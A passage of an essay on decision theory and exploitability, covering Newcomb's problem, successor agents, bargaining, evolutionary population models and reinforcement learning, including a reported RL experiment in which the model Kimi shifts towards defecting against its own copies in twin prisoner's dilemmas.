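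DiGiovanni explains Soares's other examples causally. A job candidate's resolution to be bold makes them come across as more confident, so CDT can recommend making it. A poker player controls her expression to mislead the other players. Chris Leong, a commenter, objects that trying to look like someone who won't fold isn't quite the same as being someone who won't. DiGiovanni replies that a player can become that kind of person by practice, and that the practice causes other people's reactions.

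This seems right for people who know themselves fairly well. DiGiovanni claims only that they have enough insight to remove any correlation strong enough to change their decision. The defence is weaker for a program whose code a stranger has studied, since the stranger may be able to predict the program's choice better than the program can. The rarity of Newcomb-like problems today is also weak evidence about the future, because box sellers would have a reason to appear if predictable CDT agents became common.

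### Whether the losers disappear

Competition doesn't always remove exploitable decision-makers. Bales gives the example of company boards. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. If the board decides by majority vote, its preferences run in a circle like those of the man with the apple, even though each member's preferences are consistent. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards still vote this way. Democracies can also end up with circular preferences as governments change. Bales infers that either the exploitation rarely happens or voting has benefits that outweigh it.

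A board can also protect itself by refusing to reopen questions it has settled. It could then keep majority voting, and nobody could lead it through a cycle of votes. A customer can protect himself in the same way by deciding never to buy sealed boxes from people who can predict his choices.

Bales adds that developers could put the effort needed for complete protection into something more useful, such as teaching a system to understand the stock market. A system that represents the world in enough detail also couldn't do all the computation needed to satisfy every requirement of consistent preference. Greater intelligence may make consistency harder. Many animals come closer to satisfying the standard axioms than people do, perhaps because people draw finer distinctions and so have more preferences to keep consistent.

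He therefore expects development to push AI systems towards resisting exploitation mainly in common situations where exploitation is a serious risk. If so, a system would learn to refuse the exploitative offers it meets often, but its behaviour in Newcomb's problem, or on receiving a letter about termites, could be almost anything.

Selection by competition also requires competitors. In a 2018 discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Michael Cohen put the chance of a good outcome above 99% if people built a superintelligent system that shared their goals and followed CDT. He argued that if the first such system had no limits on what it could do, it would prevent anyone from ever building anything able to challenge it. A more limited system would count as a success only if it could also prevent challengers. In either case, a better decision theory would bring no further benefit.

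Yudkowsky agreed that a CDT system might be safe for a limited task if it considered only a narrow range of events, wasn't generally superintelligent and couldn't freely modify itself. He thought CDT unsuitable for anything more ambitious. Cohen's reply seems to show that a system with no rivals faces no pressure from them. But it depends on one system gaining a lead that no rival could overcome before it has to bargain with anybody, and Cohen himself said that resting his case on this would concede a good deal. His argument doesn't remove the pressure where several systems of similar ability exist.

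### What a causal decision theorist would turn herself into

A CDT agent who foresees exploitation doesn't have to give up CDT. If she can bind herself before the box seller has examined her, she will commit to refusing the boxes, because committing to buy either box would cause the seller to leave that one empty. Likewise, she will commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem if she can do so before the prediction is made. As Schwarz points out, someone who has really bound herself no longer has a decision to make when the boxes arrive, so taking one box doesn't conflict with CDT.

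An agent may not know which exploiters she will meet, and would then want a general solution. An AI system might rewrite its own code or build a successor. CDT recommends a successor called "son of CDT", which takes a prediction into account only if the rewriting could have influenced that prediction.

Suppose the agent finishes rewriting herself at noon on Monday and faces Newcomb's problem on Wednesday, with an opaque box that she hasn't looked into. An EDT agent rewriting herself at the same time would build something different:

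| How the predictor made the prediction | CDT agent's successor takes | EDT agent's successor takes |
|---|---|---|
| Examined the successor on Tuesday | One box | One box |
| Examined the original agent on Sunday | Both boxes | One box |
| Worked on Tuesday from Sunday's scan of the original | Both boxes | One box |

On Monday, the CDT agent reasons that nothing she builds can change Sunday's scan, so a two-boxing successor will collect an extra $1,000. The EDT agent treats her choice of successor as evidence about what the scan showed, so she builds a one-boxer. In the last case, the prediction comes after the rewriting but isn't affected by it, so son of CDT takes both boxes.

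Son of CDT can also cooperate with copies of itself made after the change, because the change caused them to cooperate too. It defects against a copy of the original agent made on Sunday, or against a twin so far away that no signal could reach it. Self-correction therefore doesn't lead all agents to the same theory, because it can stop at son of CDT, which differs from FDT.

Bales describes a similar case involving preferences. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make its successor consistent, it has to reverse one of these preferences, say the last, so that the successor prefers A to C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The original system prefers C to A, so by its standards the successor is paying to make things worse. The original system therefore has a reason to leave the cycle in place.

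### Whether the successor still loses when it bargains

Cohen asked Yudkowsky why a CDT system couldn't replace itself with an unexploitable one before any dangerous rival appeared. Yudkowsky answered that a follower of logical decision theory (LDT) would ignore the attempt. When the two have $10 to divide, the LDT agent rejects any offer below $9.99, whether it comes from the CDT agent or from a successor the CDT agent built. The CDT agent foresees this and sees no way to change it, so she builds a successor that will accept one cent, because one that refused would get nothing. In Yudkowsky's view, the system therefore remains exploitable through every round of self-improvement.

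Cohen objected that this requires the LDT agent to decide who counts as a successor. Some human has already followed CDT, and if that makes every later agent a descendant of CDT, the LDT agent will treat everyone this way. But if it treats any kind of agent fairly, a CDT system will notice and build that kind. Yudkowsky replied that son of CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to converge on. Cohen answered that it could be "literally anything", because CDT's choice of successor depends on which adversaries it expects. Another participant, Linda Linsefors, pointed out that the LDT agent would have to know the successor's history, which the successor could try to hide.

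To help show who is right, suppose the CDT agent is building a successor that will propose the splits. A flexible successor offers $9.99 if it can't get a deal for less, while a firm one never offers more than $5. Let r be the probability that the responder will read the successor's code and accept the best deal it allows. Otherwise she holds out for $9.99 regardless of the code.

The flexible successor gets one cent from both kinds of responder, since one who reads its code can see that it will give way. The firm successor gets

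r × $5 + (1 − r) × $0 = $5r

This is more than one cent whenever r is above 0.2%. A CDT agent would prefer the flexible successor only if she were almost certain that a successor's firmness would go unrewarded.

That favours Cohen, but the result changes if the successor can also read the responder's code. It could give way only to responders who will never accept less than $9.99 and be firm with the rest, earning an average of $5r + $0.01(1 − r) per deal. The CDT agent prefers this successor to both of the others because she takes the mix of responders as given. But a responder who foresees what she will build has a reason to become one who never accepts less. If enough responders do so before the rewriting, r falls towards zero and the successor gets about one cent per deal.

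Yudkowsky's claim holds best among agents who can read each other perfectly, where the successor knows exactly which demands it cannot change. A successor is safer if it can't tell the two kinds of responder apart or if its own origins are unknown. An LDT proposer can refuse the responder's terms because it considers how its own procedure influences the terms she chooses. It still isn't guaranteed a good deal, since two LDT agents can race to commit first.

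### Acting on a disposition that nobody responded to

DiGiovanni argues that commitments remove any clear selection pressure towards the rivals of CDT. In his view, selection favours agents who benefit from how observers respond to them, rather than agents who act as though they had influenced an observer when they couldn't have.

One of his targets is a bet that Soares describes. Alice and Bob know that a market will offer them one of two trades with equal probability. In one, Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, and in the other the reverse happens. They can't trade with each other. If both accept whichever trade comes, each expects to gain $499,999.50. But once the offer arrives, whoever stands to lose $1 would rather refuse. Soares says that LDT agents will accept anyway, and so profit more than others.

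DiGiovanni answers that CDT agents could commit before the draw to accepting the bet. An LDT agent has an advantage because she can decide to cooperate when the bet is offered, even if she hadn't foreseen it. But this benefits her only if her decision is closely tied to her partner's, and using the same decision theory doesn't ensure that here, just as it doesn't in bargaining.

The commenter interstice thought this conceded the point. Before the coin toss in a counterfactual mugging, a CDT agent would commit to paying on tails. If she didn't expect that particular offer, she would still have a reason to commit to paying in all similar situations, which interstice considered essentially the same as adopting LDT. If she made no such commitment, she would earn less than an LDT agent. DiGiovanni replied that he meant an agent who faces the request without having had an earlier chance to commit.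 Paying then costs her $100 and causes nothing good.

This reply only half succeeds. Selection works on what agents do, and their earnings don't depend on whether they could commit. Suppose a predictor secretly scans people and then offers each one Newcomb's problem. If its predictions are perfect, those disposed to take one box leave with $1,000,000 each. Son of CDT leaves with $1,000 if it was scanned before it rewrote itself. Nobody could influence the scan by committing, but the predictor still responded to each agent's disposition. An honest coin-toss mugger likewise pays agents who would have paid him, whether or not they ever committed to it. In an environment with many predictions of this kind, selection would favour FDT's behaviour over son of CDT's.

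DiGiovanni's argument is stronger where nobody responds to the agent's disposition. In his better example, an agent whose values and beliefs make an aggressive demand look worthwhile is about to bargain with others who can't see what she has decided. She gains nothing by making a modest demand on the grounds that it would have helped her if the others could have seen her decision. A liar who pretends to have tossed a coin doesn't respond to an agent's disposition either.

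A rule of always acting as if others can see one's disposition may still survive because it is simple. DiGiovanni accepts that LDT might be the simplest generalisation of the beneficial commitments. If an agent following such a rule wrongly pays $100 in one encounter out of fifty, the mistake costs an average of $2 per encounter. Selection will then favour a more discriminating rule only if telling the cases apart costs less than that.

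Another objection, from Leong, was that if CDT agents often modify themselves to act like LDT agents, it would be broadly accurate to say that other theories are outcompeting CDT. DiGiovanni compared this to the claim that consequentialism defeats itself. A consequentialist who follows strict rules because she expects them to produce the best results remains a consequentialist. On this view, a CDT agent who binds herself to cooperate is still following CDT.

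Part of this disagreement is only about what to call the agent after she has changed. The rest is about cases such as Sunday's scan, where son of CDT and FDT choose differently. Another commenter noted that a real system may have had no clear decision theory before it began to reflect. It might settle on something like FDT without ever having been a CDT agent, in which case the argument about successors wouldn't apply.

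Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, has suggested that an AI system would ideally work out decision theory by doing philosophy well, rather than rely on the theory it started with. He considers bad philosophy a serious risk. For example, a system might spend too long simulating another agent, which would give that agent a reason to commit to harsh terms. DiGiovanni doubts that intelligent reasoning must lead to one-boxing, because he knows of no objective measure that shows one-boxing is better without already assuming that it is.

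### Whether winnings can rank the theories

The best-known argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up rich. Philosophers call it "Why ain'cha rich?", after the question a one-boxer might ask a two-boxer. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, it is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed discusses at any length in his book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. Two-boxers usually reply that one-boxers only had better options. They can say this and still agree that rationality is about winning. The two-boxer in *Why one-box?*, an imagined debate between the two sides, does agree, and takes winning to mean ending up with the most utility. She compares the two choices with the contents of the boxes held fixed, and by that comparison two-boxing wins.

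Caspar Oesterheld has argued, in a post on the lack of performance metrics for CDT and EDT, that there is no agreed way to say which theory does better even in a single problem. He thinks that choosing a measure is probably as hard as choosing a theory, because plausible measures and plausible theories match up so easily. Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor and the termite letter with a perfect one show how:

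| What the measure compares | Winner in Newcomb's problem | Winner with the termite letter | Theory that agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average results of each policy, over everyone who might face the problem | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Refusing, by $990 | FDT or UDT |
| Results of each act, with the boxes or the house held fixed | Two-boxing, by $1,000 | Refusing, by $1,000 | CDT |
| Average results of people who have the same information and choose each act | One-boxing, by $979,000 | Paying, by $999,000 | EDT |

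One defender of FDT thought that an experiment could show that EDT gives the wrong answer in the termite problem. It would put a thousand people through the problem, half of them with termites. The average loss is $500,500 if everyone would pay and $500,000 if everyone would refuse, so refusing saves an average of $500. But an evidentialist could count only the people who received letters, among whom the payers lose far less, so the result depends on whom the experiment counts.

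This is a serious problem for using winnings to show that a theory is rational, but a smaller one for the claim that selection favours the theory. If wealthier agents leave more copies, the process itself sets the standard of comparison, which is how much each agent has. Homeowners who refuse to pay will then tend to displace those who pay. A process that compared only people who had received letters would favour payers. Which group selection favours therefore depends on how it works, and neither result would show that the survivors reason better.

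In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), Jesse Clifton and DiGiovanni extend the criticism from decision theories to rules for forming beliefs. They consider several possible meanings of "winning" and find that none gives much guidance.

Avoiding exploitation might mean never choosing a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another. Arguments of this kind show that an agent's behaviour must look as if she were maximising expected value with *some* set of probabilities. They don't establish which probabilities, or that she must calculate with any. An agent with imprecise probabilities can also avoid certain losses by ruling out plans that her earlier self would have considered worse on every set of probabilities, then choosing among the rest on other grounds.

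Winning might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some learning methods provably approach the best possible results if the agent can keep trying and can see how each attempt turned out. The proofs don't cover decisions that she can make only once or whose results she will never observe. A rule's past success justifies using it again only if she has reason to think that whatever made it work before still applies. For example, someone who judges people well by instinct may still do badly by picking stocks that way.

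Finally, people may say a theory wins when it recommends what already seems right to them, such as throwing away the letter about termites. Clifton and DiGiovanni object that this is an intuition about the act, not a measure of the theory's performance. They conclude that the choice of decision theory has to rest partly on principles people accept for their own sake, such as a preference for simpler hypotheses.

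Bales similarly concludes that an observer with enough freedom to choose an agent's goals can describe any behaviour as maximising expected utility. For example, the man who paid three pennies for his own apple can be described as consistent if he wanted first a banana, then a carrot, then an apple. So we can infer little about how an agent decides from the fact that it survived exploitation unless we also know what it wants.

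Some readers of *Winning isn't enough* doubted that anyone holds the view it attacks, since few people claim that avoiding certain losses settles every choice. Another reader defended talk of winning because it helps people notice that a choice can prevent the situation in which they would make it. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent who would take both boxes when she sees the million will rarely see it. A payoff table that only lists her options after she sees the million omits this. That is a good reason to compare policies as well as acts, though causal decision theorists will still judge the act separately.

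*Decision Theory Anti-realism* goes further and denies that there is a fact about which theory is better. It compares the dispute to an argument about the best programming language. When one language displaces another, this shows that it suited the work people had, and perhaps that many others were already using it, but not that it is true. One commenter proposed studying decision theories in the same spirit, by letting agents who follow them compete in a simulated world. Whoever builds that world must still decide how often the agents meet predictors, when the predictions are made and what the winners gain.

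## What evolutionary models favour

A population model is a simple simulated world of this kind. It starts with a few dispositions and the share of the population that has each. Agents meet, act on their dispositions and collect payoffs, and the dispositions that earn more become more common. A standard rule for this is

new share = old share × (average earnings of that disposition ÷ average earnings of everyone)

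Suppose 10% of agents earn 11 each and the rest earn 10. The average is 10.1, so the richer group's share of the population grows to 10% × 11 / 10.1, or about 10.9%. If the earnings stay the same, it will reach half after about 23 rounds. Huck and Oechssler (1998) point out in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* that this growth can represent genetic inheritance or children taking after their parents and peers.

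### When like meets like

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, while defecting changes neither. If agents meet at random, cooperators and defectors are equally likely to get a cooperative partner. Cooperators' average payoff is therefore always 1 lower than defectors', and they die out.

Meetings often aren't random, because relatives live near each other and people choose their company. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), examined what such correlation does to evolutionary models. Suppose each agent meets its own kind with probability 0.5 and otherwise meets someone at random. This probability is called the assortment. If x is the share of cooperators, then

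P(partner cooperates | agent cooperates) = 0.5 + 0.5x

P(partner cooperates | agent defects) = 0.5x

The average earnings are therefore

Cooperators: 3 × (0.5 + 0.5x) − 1 = 0.5 + 1.5x

Defectors: 3 × 0.5x = 1.5x

Cooperators earn 0.5 more regardless of how many there are, so they take over. In general, cooperators take over in this game whenever the assortment times the benefit exceeds the cost, a condition biologists call Hamilton's rule. Here, that requires an assortment above one third.

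The calculation weights each payoff by its probability *given* the agent's own behaviour, as EDT does. Skyrms argues that the right framework for evolution with correlation is the one in Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision*, the classic statement of what is now called EDT. When agents meet at random, the formula uses the same probabilities for both acts, as CDT does when an agent can't influence her partner.

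The formula gives cooperators' average payoff and would apply equally to bacteria, so it doesn't show that evolution produces followers of EDT. Some agents who follow EDT would defect in this population. Suppose a woman knows her own inclinations, and relatives meet often because they live close together. She can already judge from where she lives how likely she is to meet a relative, and from her inclinations how that relative probably thinks. According to the tickle defence, defecting then gives her little further evidence about her partner, and it leaves her 1 better off, so EDT and CDT both recommend it. But her relatives reason the same way, so she mostly meets defectors, and her family shrinks relative to families who cooperate out of habit.

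Selection can also make a harmless act rarer. If the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer ran in families, smokers would leave fewer descendants and smoking would decline, although no smoker would have lived longer by giving it up.

Selection also stops matching EDT once agents receive information. In the termite letter case, for example, selection depends on the average result for everyone who would pay, including those who never got a letter. It therefore favours what EDT recommends before the letter arrives, not afterwards.

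These results depend heavily on the correlation, and some critics of Skyrms have questioned whether it is realistic. Correlation can also favour defectors, since those who can choose their partners will seek out cooperators to exploit. Suppose half the population cooperates, but cooperators meet each other only 25% of the time and defectors meet cooperators 75% of the time. Cooperators then average −0.25 and defectors 2.25, a gap of 2.5, compared with 1 if meetings were random.

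### When others can see a disposition

An agent's disposition can also earn it money by changing how others treat it. Economists study this with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. Agents choose rationally given their preferences, but the preferences spread according to how much money they earn. Someone who enjoys revenge will therefore take it even when it costs them money, and economists use the model to work out whether the taste for revenge survives.

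Huck and Oechssler apply the approach to a reduced ultimatum game. With $10 to divide, suppose the proposer can offer only $5 or $1. "Accepters" take either offer. "Refusers" resent an offer of $1 enough to reject it. Everyone plays both roles, and as proposers both types simply try to make money. A proposer who doesn't know whom he faces will offer $1 if more than five ninths of responders are accepters, since he then expects more than 5/9 × $9 = $5. In a large population, the responders get:

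| What proposers know | Accepter gets | Refuser gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each responder's type | $1 | $5 |
| Only that more than 5/9 are accepters | $1 | $0 |
| Only that fewer than 5/9 are accepters | $5 | $5 |

Güth and Yaari assumed that players can recognise each other's preferences. Refusers then earn $4 more and take over without ever having to reject an offer. If proposers can't tell the types apart, the result depends on the starting mix. Refusers who begin as a small minority lose $1 per offer and disappear. If they begin as more than four ninths of the population, every proposer offers $5 and both types earn the same, so chance could still reduce the number of refusers until unfair offers pay again.

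Several economists have used the same idea to explain emotions that seem irrational. Robert Frank's *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) observes that a blush can embarrass a liar, but being known to blush is a great advantage when people need to trust you. His model covers situations where people have to bind themselves to actions they will later find unattractive, as the passenger does in Parfit's hitchhiker. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* extends the idea to threats, which a person known for his temper can make credibly. Güth's *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995) finds that a disposition to harm those who have harmed you can spread even though retaliation comes too late to prevent the damage. The theory has since reached psychology, where Reed and DeScioli's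 *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (2017) discusses smiles and scowls as credible messages.

None of these emotions requires an unusual decision theory. Like Schwarz's proud blackmail victim, an angry man who wants revenge more than money can follow CDT and still reject an offer of $1.

### Refusing unseen

Refusers can sometimes spread without anyone recognising them, if the group is small. Suppose five accepters and one refuser each play everyone else in both roles. The refuser is still too rare to be worth a fair offer, so all the proposers offer $1. Their total earnings are:

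| | As proposer | As responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each accepter | 4 × $9 = $36 | 5 × $1 = $5 | $41 |
| The refuser | 5 × $9 = $45 | $0 | $45 |

The refuser earns more than the others because she is the only one who never has to make an offer to a refuser. If she had accepted every offer, all six would have earned $50. Her refusals cost her $5 and each of the others $9, so she earns $45 and they earn $41. Huck and Oechssler prove that, given these amounts, the refuser earns the most in any group with fewer than 10 members. If the unfair offer is only one cent, this holds for any group with fewer than 1,000 members, because refusing it costs so little.

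Once there are enough refusers, everyone offers $5. Huck and Oechssler extend the result to large populations divided into small groups, where fair offers prevail almost all the time in the long run if mutations are rare. They assume that players know how many refusers are in their group, which they admit is demanding. The theorem also does not specify how long the long run is.

Whether agents can observe each other's preferences matters much more in large, well-mixed populations. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when nobody can observe preferences, stable populations play a Nash equilibrium of the game played for money. Their result allows for a population where everyone offers $5, because people willing to refuse unfair offers lose no money when nobody makes such offers. But it rules out a stable population where refusers keep losing money by refusing and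 get nothing back.

They also found that occasionally giving agents a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences can destabilise some equilibria, even those where anyone who deviated alone would get a lower payoff. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that all such equilibria survive if the signal is almost uninformative, however often agents receive it.

In the $10 game, whether refusing spreads depends on how accurately proposers can identify refusers. Suppose only 1% of responders are refusers. If a quarter of proposers can see a responder's type with certainty, a refuser averages 0.25 × $5 = $1.25 and an accepter gets $1, so refusing spreads. If instead every proposer sees a sign that is right 90% of the time, then out of 1,000 responders, 9 of the 10 refusers show the refuser's sign, but so do 99 of the 990 accepters. A proposer who sees the sign is still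 probably facing an accepter, so he offers $1 and the refuser gets nothing. The box seller, by contrast, makes money with predictions only slightly better than chance. A prediction accurate enough to exploit an agent may therefore be too inaccurate for her to benefit from being hard to exploit.

Accepters also have a reason to imitate refusers. If more than five ninths of the people who show the refuser's sign would take $1, proposers will ignore the sign. Frank's blush is useful because it is hard to control, but some game theorists doubt that people's faces reveal their intentions so reliably. A complete model would have to explain why a sign stays honest instead of assuming it. Correlation can partly make up for poor visibility, since unselfish preferences can spread unseen if people who have them meet each other often enough.

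### Newcomb's problem with two populations

*An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (Albert and Heiner, 2001) applies this method to the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers. Its model randomly pairs members of a population of predictors with members of a population of agents. Each predictor observes the agent's type and infers from it what she will choose.

Albert and Heiner model the evolution of two types of agent who face Newcomb's problem. "Backtrackers" take their own predictability into account when they calculate expected utility, so they take one box. The others ignore their predictability, following what Albert and Heiner call the Disconnection Principle, and take both boxes. Evolution favours the backtrackers if the predictors can predict what agents will choose.

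Albert and Heiner give an explicit causal analysis to show that the result doesn't require choices to influence the past, as a causal decision theorist might suspect it does. An agent's type exists before the prediction, so it can affect both what the predictor sees and what the agent later does.

The result depends on predictors being able to observe types. If they knew only how common each type was, both types would find the same amount in the opaque box on average. Two-boxers would then earn $1,000 more and take over the population. So the model resolves the dispute only for environments where prediction works. It still shows that agents who reason causally can lose out in a world with ordinary causes.

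Like any evidence that a pressure produces one-boxing, the model does not show which decision theory the winners follow. An agent who reasons causally but dislikes transparent boxes would do as well as a backtracker if the predictor could recognise her. To separate EDT from FDT, the model would have to include a case like the termite letter.

It also matters whether predicting is worth the trouble. A population of predictors who gave away millions and got nothing back wouldn't last, but the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker can profit from predicting well. Suppose a ride costs the driver $400, a passenger who pays hands over $1,000, and finding out whether a stranger will pay costs $100. If a fraction y of strangers would pay, checking and then taking only payers earns the driver 600y − 100 per stranger. Taking everyone earns 1,000y − 400. The driver's best policy is therefore:

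| Strangers who would pay | Driver's best policy | Who does better |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1/6 | Drive past | Neither type |
| Between 1/6 and 3/4 | Check, and take only payers | Payers, who get the ride |
| More than 3/4 | Take everyone | Non-payers, who ride free |

If payers start out as more than one sixth of the population, they spread until they make up about three quarters of it. Beyond that, drivers stop checking and the cheats catch up. If payers start out below one sixth, no driver stops for them, so keeping promises brings them nothing. Selection can therefore favour a predictable, trustworthy disposition without making it universal, but only if the disposition is common enough to begin with.

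### Exploiters follow their victims

Profit also attracts exploiters. Suppose a blackmailer spends $1,000 investigating each potential victim, learns for certain who would pay, and demands $10,000 only from them. She breaks even when 10% of the people she investigates would pay. If 30% would, she makes an average of $2,000 per investigation, and others will start blackmailing too.

Suppose also that refusing every demand costs a person $50 a year, because she sometimes turns down a legitimate one, such as a lender's. Payers lose more than this only if blackmailers investigate more than one person in 200 each year. Above that rate, refusers spread, and once payers fall below 10%, blackmailers lose money and leave. When blackmail is rare enough, payers do better again and recover until blackmailers return.

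The two populations can keep cycling around these levels. At the balance point, a payer loses an average of $50 a year to blackmailers, exactly what refusing would cost her, so selection in this example reduces the number of payers without eliminating them. A larger demand wouldn't change the $50, because fewer blackmailers could then survive.

If blackmailers can't tell who will pay, selection can make a population easier to exploit. Refusers get the same demands as payers and lose more, so payers outcompete them. As payers spread, blackmail becomes more profitable and more common, which favours payers even more.

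The same applies to agents who follow different decision theories. CDT agents lose an average of 25 cents on each box they buy, and EDT agents lose an average of $990 each time they deal with the stranger who writes about termites. At those stakes, one deal with the stranger costs as much as 3,960 boxes, but box sellers could be far more common or sell boxes involving larger sums. Which theory earns more depends on how common each type of exploiter is and how much money each deal involves.

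The number of exploiters of each kind depends on which decision theory is common. In a population of CDT agents, box sellers profit and letter writers find nobody to exploit. If EDT agents replace the CDT agents, this reverses. A rare disposition can therefore be safe simply because nobody profits from looking for agents who have it. Similarly, extortioners do best while they are too rare to meet each other often.

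An updateless agent with an accurate prior would turn down both exploiters, so she would do better than either kind of victim while both exploiters are present. Her advantage shrinks as they leave, and if working out whole policies lowers her payoff at all, less careful agents can then start to return. If updateless agents became common, people would have a reason to approach them with untestable claims about coin tosses.

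## What training rewards in AI systems

Evolutionary models compare agents with different dispositions. Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train many AI systems, usually compares the actions of a single system and makes those that earned more reward more likely. If other agents respond to the system's general disposition, an action can look best in every trial and still belong to a disposition that earns less than another would.

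*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car. Suppose the car chooses at random each morning between careful and aggressive driving. Careful days have fewer accidents and somewhat longer journeys. But once a careful model is common on the roads, people learn that it gives way and start cutting it off, which makes its journeys much longer and removes some of the extra safety. The daily experiment couldn't reveal this, because other drivers couldn't tell which kind of day it was and so treated the car the same way on both.

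### Why learners end up taking both boxes

Bell and colleagues study value-based learners, which estimate what each action earns and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's policy, which here means its probability p of taking one box, but he can't foresee which action it will draw at random. He fills the opaque box with probability p. The average rewards are

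One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Probability of taking one box | One box earns | Both boxes earn | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.90 | 14.90 | 9.95 |
| 50% | 5.00 | 10.00 | 7.50 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 5.10 | 5.05 |

The learner only compares the two actions, and taking both boxes always earns 5 more. It therefore takes both boxes more and more often, and its income falls from about 10 to about 5.

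What a learner learns from experimenting depends on whether others can predict each experiment or only its usual behavior. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that nearly always takes both boxes will sometimes try taking only the opaque one. If the predictor can't foresee these trials, that box will almost always be empty, so more experimenting won't help. Demski and Garrabrant's would-be security guard has the same problem when it tries stealing at random. If the predictor could foresee each random choice, the learner would find the opaque box full when it took only that one, and would come to prefer taking one box.

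Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy settles down, it settles on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action it still takes is among the best available given that policy. The proof assumes that, in the long run, the learner almost always chooses an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy settles. Several standard algorithms satisfy the second assumption if they keep trying every action, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment where a small change of policy has only a small effect.

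A learner that stops experimenting can be an exception to this result. If it starts with one box and never tries both, it never discovers that both would pay more. A learner may also fail to settle at all. In "Death in Damascus", where Death goes to whichever city he expects the agent to choose, the only ratifiable policy is to pick a city by a fair coin toss. A learner that nearly always takes its current favourite can't settle on that policy. Other learners choose more randomly at first and gradually become more decisive. In a slightly altered version of the problem, Bell and colleagues found that these learners reliably reached the ratifiable mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. That mixture is also the best policy in the altered version.

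A value-based learner can also limit what it loses to the box seller. Suppose she always knows which option the learner currently favours, but can't foresee its random trials. The learner starts with estimates of zero and records its average winnings from each box. Refusing always earns zero, so the learner deliberately buys a box only when its total winnings from that box are zero or more. If the box is empty, the total falls to −$1 at worst. A random trial finds a full box and adds $2. The learner therefore never loses more than $2 in all, $1 on each box, however long the game lasts. It won't settle on refusing, though, because each random purchase raises that box's average above zero and leads the learner to buy again.

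### Training a language model against its copies

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of the model's outputs directly instead of estimating what each action is worth. Bell and colleagues left these methods to later work. In 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported an experiment using a policy-gradient method on Kimi K2.6, a language model from Moonshot AI.

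The researchers used 32 prompts to set up one-shot prisoner's dilemmas between two instances of Kimi given the same prompt. In one, two vendors at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or cut it. Others attach the payoffs to a choice within an ordinary task, such as whether to mention a river in a haiku. No prompt used words like "prisoner" or "cooperate", but Kimi reliably recognised the game. Each instance gained 1 if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one cooperated, it lost 1, and the defector gained 2 in half the prompts and 10 in the other half.

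At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by how its action would have done, on average, against the other 15. They then reinforced answers that scored above the group's average and discouraged those that scored below it. Suppose 8 of the 16 answers cooperate, and a lone defector gains 2. A cooperator faces 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, so it scores

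(7 × 1 + 8 × −1) ÷ 15 = −0.07

A defector faces 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so it scores

(8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = 1.07

The average of all 16 scores is 0.5, and defectors score above it, so training strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection. In any mixed group of this size, defectors score 17/15 (about 1.13) more than cooperators. But the group's average score equals the share of answers that cooperate, so it falls from 1 to 0 as defection spreads. The training method doesn't correct for this fall. If all 16 answers cooperate, or all 16 defect, every score equals the average and training reinforces nothing.

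A reader asked whether subtracting the average score caused the defection. The researchers replied that the subtraction only reduces noise, since defectors also have higher raw scores. Training favors defection because each answer is matched against the other answers, which stay fixed. After training, Kimi would earn more than before against any fixed opponent, although it earns less against itself.

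The researchers trained Kimi until its behaviour stopped changing, which took 70 steps. In sample answers to the vendor prompt from steps 1 and 35, Kimi reasoned that its copy would match its choice, and held the price. In the sample from step 70, it slashed the price because slashing pays more whatever the other vendor does. It still noted that an identical instance would reason the same way, and concluded that both would slash.

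EDT doesn't always recommend cooperating in this game. If Kimi knew exactly how often it cooperates, one more choice would give it no evidence about its copy, and EDT would recommend defecting. If Kimi instead considered every frequency from 0% to 100% equally likely, cooperating would raise the chance that its copy cooperates to 2/3, and defecting would lower it to 1/3. With the smaller temptation, cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and defecting has one of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating only if the copy's chance of cooperating is more than 50 percentage points higher when Kimi cooperates than when it defects, and here the difference is about 33 points.

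### What changed in Kimi's views

More surprisingly, in 1,000 samples asking Kimi for the correct decision theory, it named CDT 3.4 times as often after training as before.

They also used DTBench, a benchmark Oesterheld and others introduced in 2024. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes it as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about problems where an agent's choice gives information about similar agents. Of these, 407 test whether a model can work out the right answer, such as what a given theory recommends. The other 130 have no objectively correct answer and test the model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends one-boxing.

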